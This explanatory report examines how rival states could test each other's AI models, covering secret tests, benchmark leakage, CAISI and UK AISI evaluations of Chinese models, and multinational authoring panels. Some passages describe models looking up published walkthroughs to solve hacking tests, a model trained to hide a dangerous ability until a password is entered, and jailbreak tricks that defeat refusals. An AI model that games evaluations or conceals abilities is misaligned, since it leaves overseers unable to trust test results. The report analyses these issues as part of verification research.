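# Neutral custodians and jointly written tests for AI testing between rival states

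## Why a state distrusts a secret test written by its rival

Neutral custodians and jointly written tests are institutions that might let rival states test each other's artificial intelligence (AI) models. They are a form of verification, in which one party, the verifier, checks that another keeps to a rule. A rule might require developers, before they release a powerful model widely, to test how much it would help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. States may also want to know how capable a rival's models are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that such tests could calm a race between states, because each could see that the other was keeping to an agreement to go slowly.

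A test consists of probes, which are questions, tasks or scenarios given to a model to see how it behaves or what it can do. For example, a probe might ask the model for help breaking into a power company's network, or give it a simulated network and tell it to break in. Scoring rules turn the model's responses into a result. In a secret test, the tested side does not see the probes beforehand. The tested state is the one whose developers built the model.

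### Why the verifier wants secrecy

A developer who knows a test's questions can train a model to pass it. This can also happen by accident, because models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, including published tests and their answers. *CoEval* (2026) isolated the effect in a small experiment that trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and the small model 74%. The small model had scored only 53% on the new questions before the training, so some of its gain was real learning. *CoEval* attributes 16 percentage points of the gain to recall alone.

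Commercial models show the same thing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a check on four Chinese base models, which have been trained on text but not yet tuned to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a public test, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further questions from the same test, in order and with the answers, in one case including a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, this way. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, so a model can score well without leaked questions, but nobody could have told from the original scores which model had done so.

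A test of behaviour is probably even easier to defeat than these tests of knowledge and skill, because a developer with the list of dangerous requests can train the model to refuse exactly those and still help with everything similar. Models can also find answers during a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found models using the internet to look up published walkthroughs of the hacking exercises they were being tested on.

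The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results. In July 2026, NIST started a testing programme with data that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. For tests between states, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends that major states hold private tests which they never reveal to any other state or to the public, because a known test lets the other side "teach to the test".

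### What secrecy costs the tested state

The tested state cannot check a test it cannot see. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) formalizes this difficulty as a *mutual privacy problem*, which exists when the evaluator needs to know something the model's owner wants to keep private, and the owner needs to know something the evaluator wants to keep private. A secret test between rivals fits this definition well, because the evaluator wants to keep the probes private and the tested state needs to know them once it asks whether they were fair.

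Engineers are solving part of this problem. In the past, according to Google DeepMind (2026), either the evaluator handed over the prompts or the developer handed over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Special hardware can now hide the prompts from the developer and the weights from the evaluator while the test runs. But the tested state still has not read the prompts, so its complaint about fairness remains.

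In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise: keep a test's content private (the questions, answer key and scoring) but publish its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance test, whose publisher guards the questions and documents almost everything else. This may well be enough for a company choosing a product, but a rival state has less reason to be satisfied, because a published design does not prove that the hidden questions follow it.

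### Four complaints

Suppose that State A puts 200 secret probes to a model from State B, to see whether the model will help a hacker. A announces that the model gave harmful help on 14 of them, or 7%, and has failed. State B can object in four quite different ways. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

B may say that the probes favour A's models, language or values. A wrote all 200 in its own language, while B's developers did most of their safety training in B's. In B's language, the model would have given harmful help on only six. An author can introduce this kind of bias without noticing, because it tends to try out draft probes on the models it has to hand, mostly its own country's, and discard the probes that confuse them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) offers variety as a remedy, since a more diverse set of items is less exposed to quirks that they all share. (NAAIMES is the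 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union, but not China, work on testing methods.) Variety helps less with values. If some probes are requests for help in getting round a state's internet controls, A may score that help as harmless and B as a crime, and adding more probes will not settle which of them is right.

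B can also object to how the test was run and scored. A's tester gave A's own models one attempt at each probe and B's model fifty, and counted a probe as failed if any attempt produced harmful help. Even an honest tester must make choices that affect the result. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use in a test changes the agent's measured capability. NAAIMES notes that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do. So a tester must either give every model the same prompt, which will suit some better than others, or look for the best prompt for each, in which case the result depends on how hard the tester looked. B will object to too much effort on its own model in a test for dangerous abilities, and to too little in a test of quality.

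B may also accept every score but dispute the limit for passing. A's officials set the limit at 5% after seeing that B's model scored 7% and A's best model scored 4%. The probes cannot show that 5% was the right limit. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that even if a state verifies beyond doubt that a model scores below some limit on a risk test, it still needs a separate analysis to show that the limit deals with the risk.

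The last complaint is that the test is a pretext. B may suspect that A had drafted a ban on B's models before the test began and needed a failure to justify it. B may also suspect espionage if, for example, a dozen of the 200 probes concern the maintenance software of a radar that only B's navy uses. Harack and colleagues take the danger of espionage seriously, and describe a hidden probe that checks whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern and so exposes a weakness in the tested state's forces. Secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel, but A may have good reasons to keep the probes secret. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear abilities can themselves contain sensitive security information, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, so showing them to a rival could do harm.

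The complaints about the test's content and how it is run can both be true even if its author acts in good faith. The complaint about the pass mark can be half true. An honest author did not choose the mark to produce a failure, but may have had thin grounds for choosing it, and it may happen to fall between the scores of the two countries' models. The charge that the test is a pretext concerns motive, so it is false if the author is honest. But the testers' honesty gives B little protection, because another ministry of the same government can use the result for sanctions the testers never had in mind.

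### Four jobs

A test of this kind involves four jobs. The *author* writes the probes and the scoring rules. The *custodian* holds the secret probes until they are used and controls their release. The *tester* runs the probes on the model and scores the answers. The *adjudicator* decides complaints that a probe or a whole test was unfair. When A tests B by itself, A does all four jobs, so it also judges complaints against itself.

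Domestic proposals commonly separate such jobs. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the body that licenses evaluators should not run evaluations, and that evaluators should not decide which risks call for regulation. Between rival states, the question is what B gains as A gives up each job.

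| Job taken from the rival | Complaint it can answer |
|---|---|
| Author | The probes favour the rival's models, language or values. Also the pass mark, if the new author fixes it before any model takes the test |
| Custodian | The rival showed the probes to its own developers, or swapped probes after seeing a result |
| Tester | The running or scoring was skewed. Also espionage, in part, if the rival receives only the result and never the model's answers |
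| Adjudicator | None in advance, but the tested state can take a complaint about probes, scoring or pass mark to someone other than its accuser |
| All four | *Still unanswered:* the rival will use a fair result as a pretext for sanctions |

The last row holds because A's government decides on sanctions and keeps that power whoever runs the test. An agreement could forbid using the results for trade measures, but B would have to trust A to keep that promise. The four jobs can still make a false charge of pretext less believable, because a failure that B's own experts helped to define is harder to dismiss as A's invention.

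### What "neutral" can mean

Proposals for handing these jobs to someone neutral use the word in at least three senses, and the senses lead to different institutions.

Neutrality can mean belonging to neither side. Harack and colleagues suggest that states or institutions outside the rivalry might get somewhat more access to private code and data than a rival would. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear activities on behalf of its member states. But few countries with the necessary skills are equally independent of both sides. A third state may depend on one rival for its AI chips or its defence.

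Neutrality can also mean that both rivals take part on equal terms. Baker and colleagues contrast the atomic agency with bilateral nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. Neither side was impartial, but both had the same rights. A panel with equal numbers from A and B would write probes on the same principle. The obvious danger is deadlock, because either half could block any probe that its own side's models would fail.

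In the remaining sense, the procedure is neutral because both sides can check it for themselves, so it matters less who carries it out. Harack and colleagues want the testing machinery to be built in the open, where anyone can look for faults, with only the test content kept secret. Scher and Thiergart discuss data centres that both sides trust to leak nothing, and suggest a possible "evaluations bot", an AI system that the two sides build together to carry out the test. With such a procedure, both sides can confirm that the tester ran the agreed probes on the right model, but not that the probes were worth agreeing on.

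Whether an evaluator is neutral also depends on who the parties are. Truong and colleagues describe NIST as a neutral evaluator of face-recognition software, which is fair when the parties are competing vendors. But NIST is part of the American government, so a Chinese ministry would not see it as neutral.

### What exists today

As of December 2026, no two rival states have a regime of this kind for AI. Governments test foreign models on their own, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has done with Chinese models. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, but the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) contains nothing about testing. Even within individual countries, legally binding outside testing is rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*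 (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six of them in binding law, and finds that the parties being evaluated usually evaluate themselves.

Verification researchers are fairly optimistic about keeping a test secure, but much less so about making it measure the right thing. Scher and Thiergart regard the first as mostly a set of narrow technical problems and the second as a long-term scientific task. Baker and colleagues say that writing good rules, including developing better evaluations, is an unsolved problem, and they leave open which organisations should do the verifying. NAAIMES's July 2026 guidance does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, the two points rivals would be most likely to dispute. Kalkar and colleagues add that no institutional design can guarantee a value-free evaluation, though a design can force the value choices into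 the open.

Another limit, which affects A as much as B, is that a test can show only the least a model can do, as Harack and colleagues explain. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous ability until someone enters a password, and that model could pass even a test that both governments wrote together.

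## What happens when one government tests a rival's models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the closest thing so far to State A testing State B. Since 2025 it has evaluated models from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. CAISI chose the tests, wrote some of them, ran them and scored the answers, and no outside body hears complaints. It did not need China's consent, because these developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers, so the non-public tests never passed through Z.ai's computers.

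### Eight months behind

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public. CAISI wrote one, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working software tool in another programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning tasks from the ARC Prize Foundation. That set is only "semi-private" because a few outsiders may have seen the tasks.

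CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller lag, with V4 about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were two months old.

To combine the benchmarks into one figure, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

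p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The chance of success, p, depends only on how far the model's ability, θ, exceeds the task's difficulty, δ. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI converts ability into points, and every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had 1,260 points and V4 had 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12.5 times V4's. If V4 had an even chance on a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 had one chance in ten, GPT-5.5 would have about 58%. (The 200-point rule is rounded. CAISI's later reports give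 a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14.)

The total also depends on how much each test counts. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, therefore got a fifth of the total weight, and PortBench got a tenth. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, yet finished about 200 points below it. An author who cared more about mathematics could in good faith have given it more weight and found a shorter lag. CAISI's margin of error, 28 points either way, does not account for the choice of weights.

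### Why the non-public results differ

These are some of CAISI's results for V4 and three American models:

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32%, estimated from a sample |
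| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |

DeepSeek's V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test, and by 34 points on PortBench, a non-public one. An American official could say that DeepSeek had tuned V4 to the public test and that PortBench revealed its real ability. A Chinese official could answer that Americans wrote PortBench and that it favours American models.

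The other American results fit neither account well. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 73% on SWE-Bench Verified to 41% on PortBench, about as far as V4 did. In the figures that CAISI published with its GLM-5.2 assessment, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 87% to 61%, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 81% to 78%. If PortBench simply favoured American models, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.8 should not have fallen so far. And if a large fall proved that a developer had tuned its model to the public test, OpenAI and Anthropic would have done so too. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though that test is public. PortBench is probably just a harder test that separates models with similar scores on SWE-Bench Verified. But tuning or a slant towards American models could still account for part of V4's gap.

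To check whether DeepSeek tuned V4 to SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI could collect new software problems of the same kind that appeared after V4's training ended. If V4's score dropped much more on these than the scores of American models that had matched it on the old problems, DeepSeek probably tuned it to the old ones. *CoEval* used the same design. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a check in which a DeepSeek base model's score dropped little, which is weak evidence against leaked answers. But that check used other tests, and it would not catch a developer who trained a model on similar problems but not the originals.

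To check whether PortBench is slanted, test writers outside the United States could write their own test of the same skill, moving software between programming languages. If V4 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on that test, PortBench would look slanted. CAISI could also look for individual tasks that V4 fails more often than expected for a model of its overall ability, as examination boards do when they search for unfair questions. According to a 2026 NIST report, statistical models of benchmark results can estimate the difficulty of each item. CAISI could perhaps publish such estimates without revealing the questions.

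A second test author, UK AISI, has already run such a test for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In a longer simulated attack, V4 did worse than a model seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, and CAISI found the same match using different hacking tests. This agreement makes a large slant in CAISI's hacking tests less likely, but it isn't evidence about PortBench. A Chinese critic could still object that the UK is a close American ally. UK AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

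### What CAISI's precautions cover

CAISI took several precautions against unfairness in the V4 evaluation. It committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones V4 had failed. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was working properly. On agentic tasks, it controlled the software and the computing budget so that the models competed on comparable terms. CAISI also published results that favoured DeepSeek. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven.

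Even if CAISI fixes the set of tests beforehand, critics can still object to who chose it, and outsiders have only CAISI's word for when it was fixed. The set can also change between evaluations. The GLM-5.2 assessment, published two months after the V4 one, includes a new hacking test called ExploitBench but gives no ARC-AGI-2 results. CAISI may have had good reasons for this, but being able to revise the list each time gives any test author a new opportunity to favour someone.

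Reproducing the GPQA result shows that CAISI had set up the model correctly for short science questions. It is much weaker evidence that the setup was right for PortBench, where a model works through many steps with tools and a poor match between the model and the agent software could lower the score. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and budgets. Prompt wording affects scores even in mathematics, where CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai supplies and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

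The treatment of safety filters is easier to criticize. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI switched off the developers' outer filters on American models when it measured ability, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, and switched them on when it measured how well the models resist misuse. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, as a user who downloaded them would run them. Each choice makes sense separately, but together they mean that Chinese models were compared with unfiltered American models on ability and with filtered ones on safety, although the public can only get the filtered versions. Because CAISI published these settings, a Chinese expert could at least make the complaint precisely and ask for a rerun.

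### When the answer key is political

Precautions about settings cannot help when the two governments disagree about the right answer. CAISI met this problem in its first published evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured skills or security. For example, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. But CAISI also measured how often each model repeated "CCP narratives", or claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models.

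The test used "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The percentages behind the comparison were fairly small. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models.

In December 2025, CAISI published a "CCP alignment score" for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The score is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since it published its earlier scores, so the new scores are not directly comparable with them.

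Both governments would accept the same answer to a mathematics problem, but they disagree about the correct answers to some political questions. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former American official, gives two examples of party positions in Chinese models: that the Tiananmen Square massacre did not happen, and that China's territorial claims are settled fact. The first is false on evidence that anyone can examine, while the second is a government's position in an ongoing dispute. A test that marks a model wrong for agreeing with either one combines factual errors and political disagreements in the same score.

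Questions about Taiwan show how much a test result can depend on the answer key. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a test about Taiwan's sovereignty. Two of them, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max, scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English. R1's written reasoning included the aim of accurately conveying the One China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan belongs to China. R1 would probably have passed with an answer key written in Beijing. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes Chinese developers' own political tests.

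Researchers have tried to test models without an answer key. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models and measured how far each model's answers differed from those of a comparison group. DeepSeek R1 stood out, but a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. The paper acknowledges that the comparison group was mostly Western and that a group of Eastern models could have given a different result, so choosing the group means choosing which models' answers count as normal.

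A test's author can also state their standpoint openly. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, defines a "pro-China lean" partly as describing the Chinese government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. A Chinese reader can reject that perspective and still learn something from the results. Ozerov, who works at the testing company Vals AI, found that some Chinese models plainly criticised the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". Most models were more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, and forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially. Even if rivals agreed on an answer key, they would therefore still have to settle the language and form of the questions.

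CAISI could make its measure less contentious by reporting only how often a model agrees with official Chinese positions, and leaving readers to judge those positions. The Kimi score comes close to this, although CAISI also calls it a measure of censorship. However, in a letter published by the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), the congressman Ro Khanna cites reports that CAISI no longer publishes such results, although President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for it to study Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. Khanna also cites reports that the White House ousted two heads of CAISI within months, and that others blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. If these reports are right, even scrupulous testers could not promise China that politicians would not interfere with the results.

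### Testing with an ally

In July 2026, CAISI shared the work with another government's institute, UK AISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Moonshot's model one week after its release. On ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target machine. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

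The testers also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to attack in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The two most reliable models in earlier testing had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so success there shows only that a model can attack a small and poorly defended company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

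The two institutes called these results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is also inexact, since CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier had given that model 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24%, perhaps because of a difference in set-up. But the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is much too large for such a difference to explain.

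A second government can catch the first one's mistakes and refuse to sign a conclusion it does not believe. The British institute's record also supports its claim to be even-handed, since its published tests had covered only American systems until 2026, according to Just Security. This is still far from Chinese participation, because no Chinese expert helped choose the tests and Britain is an American ally. Tests by other American allies, such as Japan, are a useful check on CAISI's figures, but they would not bring China closer to taking part. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code in October 2026, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

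### From results to restrictions

American advocates of restricting Chinese models see joint testing with allies as a way to make the restrictions more persuasive. Just Security's article argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. It proposes that CAISI and its partners regularly test Chinese models together, and that NIST turn their measurements into standards. The Commerce Department could then use the results to decide which models American companies may host, and for which uses. The article says evidence shared among allies would make restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism".

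The reasoning is sound but limited. A result is more believable when several governments reach it, particularly if some of them have little to gain from a ban. Publishing the results before a ban also gives the tested company something specific to dispute. Someone who honestly fears Chinese models would want tests before restrictions, so wanting both doesn't prove bad faith.

But a Chinese official could quote the same article to support the charge that the tests are a pretext. It calls for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers" through tighter export controls and sanctions while the testing goes on. It predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing the standards, although nobody has written them yet. It would also test for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which an American model is much less likely to fail. And it suggests inviting Taiwan to join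 the testing, which Beijing would probably treat as a provocation. None of this makes the results false, but it does show that their most enthusiastic user judged the Chinese models in advance.

American politicians have also drawn similar conclusions from opposite results. When CAISI found DeepSeek's models weak in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In November 2026, a joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited a NIST finding that a model from Z.ai, then also known as Zhipu, was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The committees' chairmen treated this strength as evidence of danger, and compared Chinese AI with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had paid to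 remove. Both arguments can be right, because a model can be unreliable for its users and still useful to attackers. But Chinese officials may conclude that American politicians would treat any score as evidence of danger.

People also disagree about whether the political findings justify a ban at all. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that researchers at the company CTGT found that models built from Chinese ones do not always keep their censorship. An American company could then use a Chinese model's skills without passing on its politics. This weakens the political argument for restrictions, but not the arguments based on hacking or hidden security flaws.

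In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered a ban on DeepSeek's technology in the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). It is unclear whether the department relied on CAISI's tests.

China's government does not appear to have replied officially to those tests, although embassy comments to individual reporters are easy to miss. It has, however, replied to related American actions. Four days after the Kimi K3 assessment, China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reported a protest against possible sanctions. In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning,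 had not read the reports but urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

The commerce ministry went further in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly on computing power, and promised countermeasures if it suppressed Chinese companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) also reports experts' warning that politicised restrictions would split the world's AI research. These objections concern distillation and sanctions, not CAISI's questions or scoring, but the ministry could make the same charge against a secret test in almost the same words.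 In its statement, the ministry also offered professional discussions with the United States on equal terms, which CAISI's tests have not so far involved.

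## How a multinational panel can write and approve probes

When State A writes a secret test alone, State B has good reason to distrust the questions. On an authoring panel, experts from both states and a few others write and approve the probes together. This would let B's experts see what their country's models will face. But those experts work for B, so A may fear that they will pass the probes to B's developers.

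No panel of rival states has written such a test for AI models. The nearest precedents are two international school examinations, in which both the United States and China have taken part, and three joint AI tests that a group of mostly allied governments ran in 2024 and 2025.

### Two examinations with many authors

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) compares 15-year-olds' reading, mathematics and science across dozens of countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it and hires specialists to develop the questions. For the 2025 round, it chose a consortium led by the Australian Council for Educational Research. Participating countries can submit questions, and their experts review the drafts for anything that would be strange or unfair to their own pupils. In Germany, according to the Technical University of Munich, state education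 ministries review the materials before the field trial, a rehearsal with real pupils. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* says that the organisers also sent countries statistical analyses of how the questions performed and asked for comments.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, has a harder secrecy problem because the people who choose the questions also lead the national teams. Under the contest's *Regulations*, each country except the host may propose up to six new problems. A committee appointed by the host picks a shortlist, which is presumably why the host sends no proposals. A jury of team leaders, with one vote per country, then chooses the six contest problems by simple majority. It also approves the translations and marking schemes before any pupil sees a problem.

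The stakes are lower in both cases, since a country doesn't face export bans when its pupils do badly. But both have required solving practical problems that an AI panel would also face.

### Agreeing what to measure

The panel has to define what the test will measure before anyone writes a probe. In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES asks evaluators to define the concept precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the concept's distinct parts separately. For example, whether a model will help a hacker depends on at least two things: whether it knows how to break into a network and whether it agrees to do so. A model that refuses and one that tries but fails are both harmless during the test, but the one that fails may become dangerous when its developer improves it.

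Even friendly governments disagree about definitions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint test, which examined agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). The participants interpreted some tasks differently, asking whether unblocking a website is always unsafe and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. China and the United States would probably disagree more sharply about unblocking a website.

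Differences between legal systems can also make a probe meaningless. One probe in the second joint test treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as a copyrighted work that a model should protect. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. A model that helped someone reprint the poem would therefore break the copyright rule in Britain but not in Canada.

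If A and B cannot agree on a subject, the panel could drop it. A narrow test of whether models will help attack hospitals, for example, would be more useful than a broad test that B rejects. The panel should also set the pass mark at this stage, because each side will later know which mark suits its own models.

Who sets the definitions may matter more than who writes individual probes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates the authority to set a test's rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from the authority to contribute tasks under another party's rules. In the third joint test, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. If B's experts wrote half the probes but A's wrote all the scoring rules, B would still have reason to complain.

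### Inviting and reviewing probes

The panel can then ask each state for a fixed number of probes, each with a proposed scoring rule and an explanation of what it measures. The joint tests offer little experience of this step because the governments mostly selected, translated and adapted existing probes. The third test's section on fraud and leaks of private information had about 156 tasks in each language. Kenya wrote ten from scratch, and the rest, including 13 that France contributed, came from public test collections. In the second test, France supplied an internal set of hacking problems, but most of the other material was public.

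Reviewers need to see how the author chose each probe, because a biased selection can look like a fair test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two equally able models that each solve half of a large set of tasks. If an author keeps only the tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will score 100% and the second zero, even if every task is sound. According to the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known set of difficult questions, had a milder form of this problem. Its makers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which made those five look worse than an equally good new model. A panel could forbid authors from trying their drafts on the models awaiting the test, but it could not easily enforce the ban for models that anyone can download.

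Wohnig and colleagues propose a platform called PeerBench, on which at least three reviewers rate each test −1, 0, 1 or 2. The test's weight in a model's score is

w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)},

where q is the average rating and ρ is the author's reputation. The largest possible contribution from reputation is 0.6. A highly reputed author whose test earns the top rating of 2 therefore gets a weight of 1.4 + 0.6 = 2. If the reviewers all give it −1, the sum is −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, so the weight becomes zero and the test no longer counts.

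PeerBench measures a reviewer's reputation by how closely their ratings match the consensus, and gives reputable reviewers more influence. This could work among researchers, but a panel of rivals should not copy it unchanged. If A and its allies supplied most of the reviewers, they could rate B's probes −1, and B's dissenting reviewers would gradually lose influence. A panel would do better to ask reviewers for written reasons and keep each side's objections separate.

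### Three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which later became NAAIMES, ran the three joint tests to improve methods, not to rank models. The United States did not take part in the third test.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages, UK for hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks, UK for hacking |
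| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one of three benchmarks | 10 in the main part | 9 in the part on fraud and leaks |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Privacy, crime, copyright, tricks for defeating safeguards, hacking | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking |

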